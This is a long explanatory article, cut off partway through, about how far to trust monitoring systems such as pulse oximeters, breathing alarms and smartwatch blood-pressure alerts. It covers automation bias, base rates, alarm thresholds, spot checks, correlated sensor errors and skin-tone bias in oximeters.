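# Trusting monitoring systems the right amount: relying on sensor data while staying able to challenge it

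## What does it mean to trust a monitoring system the right amount?

A monitoring system consists of sensors, software that interprets their signals, and a screen, light or sound that conveys the result to a person. Hospitals use these systems to track heart rate and blood oxygen, schools to watch corridors, and courts to keep track of people on bail or parole. Many people wear one on their wrist. The people who act on these systems can rarely measure the same things themselves. A nurse cannot draw blood from every patient all night, and a probation officer cannot follow each person home. They act on the system's reports and, much more often, on the absence of a report.

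Trust calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a monitoring system and how reliable it is in the case at hand. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, took up the idea in the 1980s, mainly for the operators of industrial plants and other automated equipment. They had seen people trust machines both too much and too little. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See whose definitions much later work adopts, gives examples of each. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. General advice to trust machines more, or to trust them less, could have helped in at most one of these cases.

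### From a fingertip to a decision

Much of the process is hidden from the user, as with the oxygen reading on a bedside monitor. The reading estimates the share of haemoglobin in the arteries that is carrying oxygen, which a nurse cannot see. She can see a patient gasping or turning blue, but those signs appear late and are imprecise. A laboratory can measure the share in a sample of arterial blood, but only for the moment the sample was taken.

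The sensor is a clip that shines red and infrared light through the fingertip to a detector on the far side. Haemoglobin absorbs the two kinds of light differently depending on whether it carries oxygen. The nurse can check that the clip is straight and that the hand is warm and still, but she can't see the raw signal or whether the light source has weakened with age.

Software then picks out the part of the signal that rises and falls with the pulse, compares the two colours, and converts the ratio to a percentage using a curve that the manufacturer derived from volunteers who wore the clip while giving blood samples. It also averages over several seconds. The screen shows none of these steps. The nurse does not know whether her patient resembles the volunteers, and she may not know how far the number lags behind the patient's condition.

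The screen shows a figure such as 94%, usually with a trace of the pulse and an alarm limit. A ragged trace suggests a poor signal, but the screen gives no margin of error for the figure, so a reading of 94% looks the same whether the true value is 94% or 90%. Some newer systems use machine learning to combine several signals into one risk score, which adds another conversion between the patient and the screen.

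The nurse then decides whether to adjust the clip, give oxygen, call a doctor, or, if no alarm has sounded, go and see someone else. She seldom finds out whether the reading was right, because staff rarely draw blood to check a number that looks normal. Much of the experience behind her trust in the monitor is therefore a long run of readings that nobody contradicted, which is weaker evidence than if they had been confirmed.

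### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the person is uncertain and has something to lose. Trusting a monitor therefore means expecting its output to be correct. Output includes readings, classifications, alerts, and silences that the user takes to mean all is well. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the output, whatever the user believes about it.

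Lee and See link trust to reliance through a chain from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour. Factors such as workload, lack of time and confidence in one's own skill can break the chain near its end. A nurse who doubts the oximeter may still act on it because nothing better is available, and one who trusts it completely may still check the patient every hour because hospital policy requires it. People's behaviour is therefore at best indirect evidence of what they expect from the system.

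Trustworthiness is a property of the system. In *Dynamic Calibration of Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*, Liebherr, Enkel and colleagues (2024) call a system trustworthy in a given scenario when it meets the user's requirements for that scenario, and trustworthy without qualification only when it does so in every scenario within its intended range of operation. By this definition, a monitor can be trustworthy for one purpose and not for another. An oximeter that errs by up to three points may be accurate enough for a nurse watching for a sudden collapse, but not for a doctor whose treatment decision depends on the difference between 91 and 93. Trustworthiness also changes over time, and Liebherr and colleagues mention repairs and ageing sensors as causes. A user's trust can therefore become outdated without any event to signal the change.

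Trust can rest on three kinds of information, which Lee and See call performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does, including its track record. Process is how it works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why the designers built it and whether the present use matches their intent. A nurse who has used the same monitor for two years without trouble has performance information. If she also knows that the oximeter needs a pulse in the finger, and that cold hands weaken that pulse, she has process information. This is arguably more useful at the bedside, because it helps her predict when the monitor will fail, while the track record gives only a rough idea of how often. Lee and See add that trust based on several kinds of information tends to be stable, while trust based on only one can be fragile.

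### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Calibration is one of Lee and See's three requirements for appropriate trust. They use the term narrowly, to mean how well a person's level of trust matches what the system can do. Suppose a hospital compares its monitor with blood samples and finds the oxygen reading close enough 95 times in 100. A nurse who expects it to be close enough about that often is well calibrated. A nurse who would never question a reading over-trusts the monitor, and one who wants every reading repeated under-trusts it.

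Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. Suppose the nurse works with a new monitor that is right 99% of the time and an old one that is right 80% of the time, and she expects about 90% from each. Her expectations are almost exactly right on average, but she trusts the new monitor too little and the old one too much. Resolution may also depend on whether reliability is rising or falling. Liebherr and colleagues cite findings that users respond more to a fall in reliability than to an equal rise, so they would trust a repaired monitor too little for some time.

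Specificity is how well a person's trust distinguishes between parts of a system and between moments. A bedside monitor may measure heart rate through electrodes on the chest and oxygen through a clip on the finger. If a nurse's trust has high functional specificity, a loose finger clip makes her doubt the oxygen reading but not the heart rate. If it has low functional specificity, she either dismisses the whole screen or lets a steady heart trace reassure her about the oxygen. Temporal specificity is how well her trust follows changes in reliability from moment to moment. Her trust in the oxygen reading should drop while the patient shivers and recover when he stops.

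Advice such as "trust it 90%" doesn't specify which readings to doubt. Suppose an oxygen monitor gives correct readings 90% of the time. Four in five readings come from patients who lie still with warm hands, and 99% of these are correct. The rest come from restless or cold patients, and only 54% are correct. Among 1,000 readings there are 100 errors, 92 of them in the 200 readings from restless or cold patients. A nurse who trusts every reading 90% doubts those from still, warm patients a little too much and the others far too little. If she has time to recheck 200 readings, she will catch about 20 errors by choosing readings at random, but 92 by rechecking the restless and cold patients.

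The arithmetic is the same if the difficult fifth is a group of people, such as patients whose skin or circulation differs from that of the volunteers used to build the conversion curve. The consequences are worse, because a shivering patient warms up, while these patients have a monitor that is right only 54% of the time for their whole stay. A single percentage also combines alerts and silences, although one may be much more reliable than the other, depending on how common the event is.

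### Names for what goes wrong

Over-trust and under-trust describe expectations. The matching behaviours are called misuse and disuse, terms that Parasuraman and Riley set out in 1997. Misuse means relying on automation too much, and does not imply bad intent. Disuse means neglecting or under-using it. Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse largely to false alarms, which they say often arise because the people who set the alarm threshold did not consider the base rate, or how often the condition occurs. They also use the term abuse for cases where designers and managers automate a task without properly considering the effect on the people who must work with the result. The term is useful because it moves some of the responsibility off the user. If a hospital buys monitors and then cuts the night staff until nobody can check them, the nurses will rely on the monitors whether or not they trust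 them.

People who are inclined to trust machines do not necessarily trust them too much. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that used a questionnaire meant to measure people's potential for complacency. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4% of its failures and low scorers 18.7%, the reverse of what one would expect. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine they are using.

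Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. A glance once an hour may be enough for a stable patient on a good monitor, so judging someone complacent requires a standard for how much checking was due. Automation bias means giving automated output more weight than other evidence that should count against it. Researchers had typically treated the two separately, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review that proposed a joint explanation.

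Either can lead to an omission error, in which the user misses a problem because the system did not report it. A patient on extra oxygen can breathe dangerously little while the oximeter still shows 97%, and a nurse who takes the lack of an alarm as proof that he is well may not look at his chest. In a commission error, the user acts on a wrong report despite contrary evidence. For example, the clip slips, the screen shows 78%, and the nurse calls the emergency team even though the patient is sitting up and talking to her.

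People also respond to a warning system in two ways, which Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, called compliance and reliance. In Meyer's example, a cockpit sensor warns the pilot of ice in the carburettor, which can stop the engine. Compliance is acting when the warning comes on. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, describe reliance as the tendency to refrain from acting as long as there is no alert. Since "reliance" can also mean acting on any output, "reliance on silence" is the clearer term.

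Compliance with alerts and reliance on silence can vary independently. *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports that the rate of false alarms affected only compliance, and the rate of misses (events that raised no alert) affected only reliance. Trust helped to explain why false alarms reduced compliance, but the analysis favoured the view that it did not explain the effect of misses on reliance. If that holds more widely, a nurse could ignore half the alarms on her ward and still never check a silent monitor. Her stated trust in the monitor would then not predict both habits.

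### The dispute over what calibration means

Measuring trust calibration requires measuring both the user's trust and the system's capability, then comparing them. Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, surveyed 96 experimental papers that attempted this. The most common method was to show people systems of high and low reliability and test whether they rated the reliable ones as more trustworthy. Wischnewski and colleagues point out that this comparison is only relative, so users who rank two monitors correctly may still overestimate both.

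Eighteen of the papers compared behaviour with an ideal. In one, participants searched images for dangerous vehicles and could hand images over to an automated aid. The experimenters knew the aid's reliability, so they could work out how many images a sensible person would delegate and count deviations in either direction. This gives an absolute standard, but it measures reliance rather than trust, and participants may have delegated extra images just to save effort. The survey also found little research close to hospital practice, with no field studies and only two papers from medicine. It excluded many other health papers because they aimed to raise trust regardless of what the system could do.

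Benk and Sokol (2026), in *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, take from earlier work the condition that trust is calibrated only when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Yet researchers often count how many times users agree with a system and treat the count as a measure of both trust calibration and appropriate reliance. Such a count doesn't show whether users can tell good readings from bad ones. Suppose a monitor gives 100 readings, 10 of them wrong, and a nurse accepts 90. Her acceptance rate matches the monitor's accuracy, but if she chose her 10 rejections at random, she probably rejected about nine good readings and accepted about nine bad ones.

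The causal condition also distinguishes between users whose trust is equally high. Suppose one nurse trusts the oximeter because she has compared it with blood results over several months, while a colleague trusts it just as much because the brand is famous. Wischnewski and colleagues call the colleague's kind of trust unwarranted, since neither a system's reputation nor a human-like manner makes it more reliable. The two nurses' trust looks the same while the monitor works well, but if it starts to drift, only the nurse who compares it with blood results has a way to notice. A study could tell them apart by changing the monitor's reliability, keeping its appearance the same, and measuring whose trust changes with its reliability.

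Some researchers use "calibrated" more loosely. In *How Much Trust is Enough?*, Beltrão, de Souza and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe their trust in facial recognition on a seven-step scale after watching short videos about its use in policing and payments. They propose that trust should generally be moderate to high, and they treat "I trust it completely" as a possible sign of over-trust. That answer may be a reason to ask further questions, but it can't establish over-trust because the score doesn't account for the systems' accuracy, and even moderate trust is too much if a face-matching system is bad.

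Benk and Sokol also object more broadly that calibration presupposes that someone can say whether the output was correct, and that the goals and options stay fixed while the user decides. They accept that this holds for well-defined problems but not for ill-defined ones. Their example is a hiker who follows a correct recommendation of the shorter path, finds no shelter on it when a storm arrives, and slips and injures her head. The advice was accurate and trusting it was reasonable, but "which path is shorter?" was the wrong question. They reject the reply that a better formal theory could rescue calibration by specifying what each outcome is worth and what an ideal user would do, because such a theory works only once somebody has settled the decision problem.

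Judging how much to trust a monitoring system's output requires knowing what would count as a correct one. This is simple for blood oxygen, because a laboratory can check the figure, although a laboratory test can't settle whether it is wise to wake a frail patient to treat a borderline reading. It is much harder for a school camera that labels a pupil's behaviour "aggressive", or a wristband that reports "stress", because no laboratory test can check either label. Someone has to decide what would make these labels correct before anyone can judge how much to trust them.

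## How far should an alert, a reading or a silence be believed?

Probability theory gives a standard for how far to believe a monitor when the question has a definite answer, such as whether a patient's breathing has become dangerously slow. The calculation uses three numbers: sensitivity, the share of events that set off an alert; specificity, the share of uneventful cases in which the monitor stays silent; and the base rate, how often the event occurs. A manufacturer can measure sensitivity and specificity in a trial, but the base rate depends on where the buyer uses the monitor.

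### Why most alerts for a rare event are false

Suppose a breathing monitor has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, and slow breathing occurs in 1 of every 1,000 hours that patients spend on it. A million patient-hours would give these results:

| | Slow breathing | Normal breathing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 950 | 9,990 | 10,940 |
| Silence | 50 | 989,010 | 989,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

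Only 950 of the 10,940 alerts are true, a positive predictive value of about 8.7%. Silence is far more dependable, since slow breathing occurs in only 50 of the 989,060 silent hours, or about 1 in 20,000. A nurse with well-calibrated trust would expect most of the monitor's alerts to be false and nearly all of its silences to be correct.

Bayes' rule gives the answer for any detector. If b is the base rate, s the sensitivity and f the false-alarm rate (1 minus the specificity), then:

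probability of an event, given an alert = sb / (sb + f(1 − b))

The same calculation can use odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is not. The odds after an alert are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the alert sounds when there is an event than when there is none. Here the ratio is 95% divided by 1%, or 95. Odds of 1 to 999 become 95 to 999, which is again a probability of 8.7%. For a silence the ratio is 5% divided by 99%, so after a silence an event is about 20 times less likely than before.

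Many people would guess a figure closer to 95%. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on automated searches for structural damage, calls this mistake the base rate fallacy. People expect a positive result from an accurate detector to be right, and they forget how rare the damage is. A legal version is the prosecutor's fallacy, which Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, describes as inferring that a flagged person is probably guilty because the test seldom flags the innocent.

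Here the false-alarm rate affects how far an alert can be believed much more than the sensitivity does. With perfect sensitivity and the same specificity, still only 9.1% of alerts would be true, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the figure to 49%. As a rule of thumb, an alert for a rare event is more likely true than false only if the false-alarm rate is below the base rate times the sensitivity. This has been a problem in computer security for decades. In 2000 Stefan Axelsson argued that software for detecting network intrusions needs a low false-alarm rate as well as a high detection rate. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) reports that most machine-learning detectors still raised false alarms in about 1 of 100 harmless cases, and that rare exceptions reached 1 in 1,000.

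Gathering more data about each case may not help. Pollanen imagines a surveillance system that compares 1,000 facts about each person with suspicious patterns and flags anyone who matches on at least 15. Each fact has a 0.5% chance of matching innocently, so an innocent person has about 5 matches on average and about a 0.02% chance of reaching 15. In a city of a million innocent people, that still produces about 226 false alerts. If the city also contained ten real targets and the system flagged them all, about 4% of its alerts would be true.

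An alert for a rare event can still be worth believing. Pollanen contrasts surveillance with DNA profiling, where the chance of a coincidental match is around one in a trillion. The likelihood ratio is so large that a match remains strong evidence even if the person sought is one in a million. For an alert to be credible, the false-alarm rate has to be small compared with the base rate, and "99% specific" doesn't establish that by itself.

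The base rate should fit the case at hand, which may differ greatly from the average. If the nurse has just given a patient a strong sedative and puts the chance of slow breathing at 10%, an alert from the same monitor raises it to 91%. So she can consistently act at once on this alert and doubt the one from the next bed.

The same effect appears in an Apple Watch feature that uses the watch's optical sensor to look for signs of high blood pressure. The US Food and Drug Administration cleared the feature in September 2025. Apple's 30-day validation study compared its alerts with home blood pressure monitoring. Epocrates' *Smartwatch hypertension alerts show promise but miss many cases* (2026) reports that 41.2% of people with undiagnosed high blood pressure received an alert, as did 7.7% of people without high blood pressure. These rates give likelihood ratios of 5.35 for an alert and 0.64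 for silence, so an alert multiplies the odds that the wearer has the condition by 5.35, while silence multiplies them by 0.64.

University of Utah Health's *New Study Reveals Gaps in Smartwatch’s Ability to Detect Undiagnosed High Blood Pressure* (2026) reports how researchers combined these error rates with a national health survey to see what the watch's output would mean for different users. For adults under 30, an alert raises the probability of high blood pressure from 14% to 47%, and silence lowers it to 10%. For adults of 60 and over, an alert raises it from 45% to 81%, but silence lowers it only to 34%, so an older user who takes silence to mean they don't have high blood pressure will be wrong about one time in three. The results are consistent with the same error rates for everyone, though a detector's error rates can differ between groups.

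Users of the watch and the imaginary breathing monitor therefore need nearly opposite habits. The monitor's alerts are mostly false and its silences almost always correct, while an older person's watch gives fairly credible alerts but its silence is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. General advice about alerts would mislead the users of one device or the other.

### Where to set the alert threshold

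A sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99% describe the monitor at one threshold, which is the amount of evidence it needs before it sounds. Somebody chose that threshold, and a different one would have given different numbers. Signal detection theory, which engineers developed for electronic signals in the early 1950s, separates the quality of the evidence from the choice of threshold.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses glaucoma, an eye disease that usually raises the pressure in the eye, to show how a threshold trades missed cases against false alarms. In its simplified illustration, normal eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 units and diseased eyes from 10 to 50. A pressure between 10 and 40 could come from either, so no threshold in that range avoids errors. Lowering the threshold from 30 to 20 catches more diseased eyes but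 also flags more normal ones, because more readings of both kinds now lie above it. Raising it reduces false alarms and increases misses.

Reducing both kinds of error requires better evidence, so that the two ranges overlap less. Some researchers call a detector's ability to separate the two conditions "sensitivity", but that word also means the share of events a detector catches. Swets and colleagues call the ability accuracy and measure it with the ROC curve, which plots the share of events caught against the share of non-events that trigger false alarms, at every possible threshold. The area under the curve is 0.5 for a detector that guesses and 1 for a perfect one. This area equals the chance that the detector picks out the diseased eye when given one diseased eye and one normal eye.

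The same illustration shows how far to believe a reading, as distinct from an alert. A pressure of exactly 30 is about twice as common in diseased eyes as in normal ones, and a pressure of 20 is about half as common. If 10% of a clinic's patients have glaucoma, a reading of 30 raises the probability to about 18% and a reading of 20 lowers it to about 5%. An alarm set at 30 would sound the same at 31 and 45, although no normal eye in the illustration reaches 45. Users who can see the reading as well as the alert should therefore check how far the reading is past the threshold.

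Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each real event caught. In an example from Swets and colleagues, a strict threshold for mammograms finds 80% of cancers and falsely flags 20% of healthy women, while a lenient one finds 95% and falsely flags 50%. Among 10,000 women of whom 100 have cancer, the lenient threshold would find 15 more cancers and falsely flag 2,970 more healthy women. Whether the lenient threshold is better depends on how much harm a late diagnosis does compared with a false alarm.

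A formula that Peterson, Birdsall and Fox published in 1954 turns those costs into a threshold. Let p be the probability of the event before the evidence arrives, L the cost of a miss (how much worse it is to miss the event than to respond to it) and C the cost of a needless response. The monitor should sound when the likelihood ratio of the evidence is at least:

(1 − p)/p × C/L

The threshold should be stricter when the event is rare or a needless response has serious consequences, and more lenient when a miss has serious consequences. For an event that occurs in 1 of 1,000 cases, with L at 100 and C at 10, the required ratio is about 100.

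A worked example in the National Academies' *The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* shows how much the best threshold for a positive result depends on the base rate. In the example, people are screened for a slow-growing cancer, where early detection gains half a year of life and a false positive counts as losing a twentieth of a year. If 10% of the people screened have the disease, the best threshold catches 80% of cases and falsely flags 17% of healthy people. If only 1% have it, the best threshold catches 42% of cases and falsely flags 1% of healthy people.

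A cancer test can save years of life even when its threshold is deliberately set so strict that it misses more than half of all cancers. Among 100,000 people, 1% of whom have the disease, 500 years of life would be lost without screening. The strict threshold reduces the loss to about 340 years, while a lenient threshold raises it to about 940 because it falsely flags nearly 17,000 healthy people. Screening with the lenient threshold is worse here than not screening, even though the test itself is equally good at both thresholds.

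These calculations assume that each alert leads to a full response. If staff take a quick look first, a false alarm leads only to that look, and the best threshold becomes more lenient. If a look counts as a loss of 1 unit, the required likelihood ratio in the earlier example falls from about 100 to about 10. A hospital should therefore decide what staff will do about an alert before it sets the alarm limits, and consider whether they will keep looking once false alarms multiply.

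### When a check is worth its cost

A nurse who hears the breathing alarm can call the emergency team, ignore the alarm, or go and count the patient's breaths. Let p now be the probability of slow breathing given what the monitor has just done. Ignoring the alarm has an expected loss of pL, and calling the team straight away has an expected loss of (1 − p)C. Suppose counting breaths always gives the right answer and has a loss of k. The nurse should check when pL and (1 − p)C are both greater than k.

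If L = 100, C = 10 and k = 1, a miss is as bad as 100 looks at the patient. After an alert, p is 8.7%. The expected loss is 8.7 from ignoring the alert and 9.1 from calling the team, so a check, with a loss of 1, is easily the best choice. After a silence, p is about 0.005% and the expected loss from ignoring it is about 0.005, so the loss from a check is 200 times the risk it removes.

Over the million patient-hours, ignoring every alert would cost 95,000, calling the team for every alert would cost 99,900, and checking every alert would cost 10,940. (The 50 events that raise no alert add 5,000 in each case.) The nurse therefore has good reason to check each alert, even though the low positive predictive value means that it is probably false.

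With these trade-offs, checking is the best choice when the probability of an event is between 1% and 90%. Below 1% the nurse can leave the patient alone, and above 90% she should skip the check and call the team. The sedated patient's alert, at 91%, is just high enough for her to call at once. For an older smartwatch user, the probability is 81% after an alert and 34% without one, so both cases fall within the checking range. The actual trade-offs will differ, but routine measurements with a blood pressure cuff make sense for this user either way, and the smartwatch researchers want the watch to supplement that screening. The University of Pennsylvania, which co-led the research with Utah, warns of false confidence among people who receive no alert.

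Nobody knows L and C exactly, but rough figures are often enough. Checking the breathing alert is worthwhile as long as a miss is more than about 12 times as bad as a look at the patient and a needless call is more than about 1.1 times as bad, so even a large error in the estimates would not change the decision. The rule can't, however, settle the decision problem that Benk and Sokol say must be settled first. It also obscures a difficulty when the consequences fall on different people. A needless police response harms the person stopped far more than the operator who sent the police.

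How far to trust a silence depends more on what is at stake. Checking a patient after every silent hour is worthwhile only if missing an event is more than about 20,000 times as bad as making one check. If each check takes a minute, 20,000 checks take about 330 hours of nursing, and many people would think a life is worth more than that. Hourly rounds on patients with good monitors can therefore be reasonable when the event is often fatal, but wasteful otherwise.

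Real checks also make mistakes. Suppose a check misses a share m of real events and wrongly confirms a share g of false alerts. The expected cost of checking and acting on the result is then:

k + pmL + (1 − p)gC

If counting breaths misses 10% of real events and wrongly confirms 5% of false alerts, the expected loss from checking a breathing alert rises from 1 to about 2.3, still far below the 8.7 from ignoring it.

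A bad enough check is hardly worth making. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) applies methods that engineers have long used for noisy sensors to large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. It discusses a 2023 experiment in which the language model GPT-4 judged plans for rearranging blocks. GPT-4 caught only 7 of the 45 invalid plans and wrongly rejected 1 of the 55 valid ones. A breathing check with the same error rates would cost about 8.5 per alert, barely less than ignoring the alert. Someone who made the check might also feel much safer, with almost no reason to.

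### What spot checks can show

If the nurse follows the checking rule, she will mostly leave silent monitors alone because their sensitivity is 95%. That figure comes from a trial of a working monitor, and the trial figures no longer apply after a silent failure, which is a fault that leaves the output looking normal. If a software fault has disabled the breathing alarm but the screen looks as usual, the patient is breathing slowly in 1 silence in 1,000 instead of 1 in 20,000.

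Overall accuracy would not reveal that a monitor had stopped sounding. The working monitor is right in 99.0% of patient-hours, while one that never sounds is right in 99.9%, because events are rare and it raises no false alarms.

Even if the alarm is dead, checking a single silence still isn't worthwhile, since the expected loss from not checking is only 0.1 looks. But the losses add up over later cases, and a million patient-hours on a dead alarm would add 950 missed events, a loss equivalent to 95,000 looks. A spot check tests the monitor more than the patient, so its value includes all the later cases in which people will rely on the monitor's silence. If there is a 1% chance of a fault that would otherwise go unnoticed for 100,000 patient-hours, the expected loss is 95 looks, so tests that would reliably find the fault are worth up to 95 looks.

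The number of checks limits what a clean record can establish. If the true error rate is p, the chance of n correct results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn’t happened yet*, sets this equal to 0.05 and solves for p. This shows that after n independent checks without an error, one can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, describe the approximation as very accurate for large n.

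Three hundred clean checks therefore support only the claim that the error rate is under 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, a run of 300 checks without an error would still happen about 5% of the time. Supporting a claim of under 0.1% takes 3,000 clean checks. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or complications in their series of operations. After 60 operations without a death, a surgeon could rule out only a death rate above about 5%, with 95% confidence.

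Everyday experience is even weaker evidence. Wickens's *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias* gives the example of automation that fails 0.1% of the time across all its users, so the typical user never sees a failure. Someone who has used such a system 500 times has about a 60% chance of having seen no failures. Even if that person had verified all 500 results and found no failures, the results would support only the claim that the failure rate is under 0.6%, and as the nurse with the oximeter showed, people verify very few.

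The kind of check matters as much as the number of checks. Comparing an oximeter with a blood sample tests the oximeter every time, because any reading may be wrong. Checking a patient whose breathing monitor is silent usually doesn't test the alarm, because the patient is usually fine. If the alarm has failed and about 1 in 1,000 random checks of silent patients would find a missed event, 300 checks have about a 26% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance takes about 3,000. A technician who feeds the monitor a simulated episode of slow breathing will discover the failure on the first attempt. By the rule of three, 60 simulated episodes without a miss support a miss rate below 5%, provided the simulation resembles real patients.

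The rule also assumes that the checks are independent and that the error rate has stayed the same. A hospital can learn little about how reliable readings are on cold, restless patients from 300 comparisons on warm, still ones, and it may learn little about this year's software from 300 comparisons on last year's. Samani and Atkeson advise estimating reliability again after any change, and giving old results less weight when reliability may drift without a known cause. They also recommend continuing to check a random sample even when errors are rare, because a system that stops checking a source after a good record will not detect if that source gets worse.

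Rechecking the readings most likely to be wrong still finds more errors, but random checks give a fair estimate of the error rate. A hospital can combine the two if it records how likely it was to check each reading. In the earlier example, 100 of 1,000 oxygen readings were wrong. Suppose staff check all 200 readings from cold or restless patients and find 92 errors, then check a random 100 of the other 800 and find 1. Each reading checked in the second group represents eight, so that 1 error counts as 8, and the estimate is 92 + 8 = 100 errors in 1,000. Dividing the 93 errors found by the 300 checks would give 31%, about three times the true rate.

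### Why two sensors may be little better than one

A second sensor is an obvious safeguard. If two sensors are each wrong 5% of the time and fail independently, both are wrong in 5% of 5% of cases, or 0.25%, so a user who sees them agree could be very confident in the reading.

Sensors that sit on the same patient, share a power supply or run the same software often fail for the same reason. Suppose two sensors are each wrong 5% of the time, and a fifth of those failures have a shared cause. That cause makes both wrong 1% of the time. Their other failures, about 4% each, coincide by chance about 0.16% of the time. Both sensors are therefore wrong together about 1.2% of the time, nearly five times the 0.25% expected if sensors with the same 5% error rate failed independently.

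Shared errors have a larger effect on alerts for rare events. Suppose a ward adds a second breathing monitor, also with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, and staff respond only when both sound. If the monitors' errors were independent, a million patient-hours would produce about 900 true joint alerts and 100 false ones, so 90% of joint alerts would be true. If a fifth of each monitor's false alarms and misses came from a shared cause, such as a patient who keeps moving, there would be about 910 true joint alerts and 2,060 false ones, so only about 31% would be true. A nurse who multiplied the two likelihood ratios as if the monitors were independent would still put the probability at 90%, almost three times too high.

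Repeated readings from one sensor can also share errors. Pollanen roughly estimates that a year of daily observations carries about as much information as six independent ones if their errors stay correlated for about 30 days. Ten reassuring readings taken in ten minutes from a pulse oximeter on a cold finger may provide little more information than one.

Averaging can't remove an error that every source makes. Samani and Atkeson cite a study of molecule design in which every language model tested underestimated the same quantity, so giving some models more weight than others could not correct it. They conclude that when sources share causes of error, their agreement makes them seem more reliable than they are, and they recommend testing each source against an independent reference on the same cases.

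Someone choosing a second source should therefore consider what could make both sources fail together, as well as how often each fails. A less accurate second sensor can be more useful if it fails for different reasons. If the first sensor is wrong 5% of the time and the second is wrong 10% of the time, for unrelated reasons, both are wrong together 0.5% of the time. That is less than half the rate for the two 5% sensors with a shared cause of failure. For a doubtful oxygen reading, a second clip on the same cold hand would add little. The nurse would learn more by moving the clip to an earlobe, sending a blood sample to the laboratory, or looking at the patient.

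## How do error and bias get into the output without showing?

A monitor may perform worse in everyday use than it did in trials. Errors can enter when the sensor measures, when software interprets the measurement, and when the screen presents the result. Most of these errors leave a display that looks the same as a correct one, and some affect certain groups of people far more than others.

### Faults in the measurement

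Drift is a slow change in how a sensor responds, usually because a part ages. If an ageing oxygen sensor's readings rise by 0.1 points a month, a nurse who compares today's readings with yesterday's will notice nothing, but after two years the sensor will show a true 91% as a reassuring 93%. Comparing the sensor with an independent reference would reveal the error, but a simulator doesn't always provide one. Technicians can test an oximeter with a device that imitates the pulse signal from a finger. According to the FDA's draft guidance for manufacturers, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), these devices can't establish whether the oxygen figure is accurate, because they may not reproduce everything about a real finger that affects the light. An alarm can therefore work in a simulated episode even if the monitor's readings are wrong.

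An artefact is a signal that comes from something other than what the sensor is meant to measure. When a patient shivers or scratches, the movement changes how much light reaches the oximeter's detector, and the software may register this as a pulse. An ankle tag can similarly record movement while its wearer is asleep at home. Artefacts matter most when the true signal is weak. In the FDA's example of poor circulation, the pulse changes the light by only 0.3%, so even a small disturbance can obscure it.

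If the oximeter's clip falls off, the signal disappears. Designers can make the device blank its screen, sound an alarm, or keep showing the last value. A frozen value is dangerous because it looks like a stable patient's reading, and the screen may still show 97% while the patient's oxygen falls. The FDA draft recommends that oximeters indicate when the signal is inadequate and when the figures are out of date because more than 30 seconds pass between updates.

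Software later in the pipeline can also fill a gap with an assumed value that looks like a measurement. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, describe a model used at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group. If a patient's record did not say how they were receiving oxygen, the software assumed they were breathing room air. That is probably right for most patients, since staff have little reason to record oxygen they are not giving. But a patient on extra oxygen whose nurse had not yet recorded it would look healthier than they were, because a saturation of 94% is more worrying in someone who needs extra oxygen to reach it.

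### Five oximeters and the colour of skin

An oximeter can also give a biased reading when the clip is straight, the hand is warm and every part is working. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) measured this bias in the EXAKT study, *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, which the BMJ published in January. They tested five fingertip oximeters that England's National Health Service (NHS) had supplied to covid-19 patients for use at home.

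The study took place in 24 intensive care units between June 2022 and August 2024. Its 903 patients were on ventilators and already had a line in an artery for routine blood tests. Just before drawing a routine sample, staff put two of the five oximeters on fingers of the same hand, let the readings settle and wrote them down. A laboratory-grade analyser then measured the true saturation of the blood. This produced 5,656 blood measurements and 11,018 oximeter readings paired with a blood value. Doctors used a separate oximeter for care decisions.

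Many earlier studies used ethnicity as a stand-in for skin tone or compared skin with a colour chart. EXAKT's researchers used a handheld spectrophotometer, which measures the light that skin reflects, and took four readings from the back of each patient's hand. They used the skin's lightness and yellowness to calculate an angle, which is 55° or more for very light skin and below −30° for dark skin. They deliberately recruited more patients with darker skin than a random sample would contain, and 150 of the 903 patients were in the dark category.

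For the same blood oxygen saturation, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher in a patient with typical dark skin (−44°) than in one with typical light skin (46°), depending on the device. All five devices also overestimated low saturations and underestimated high ones. The higher readings in darker-skinned patients could therefore reduce the error at high saturations, but they increased it at low saturations, where an overestimate can delay treatment.

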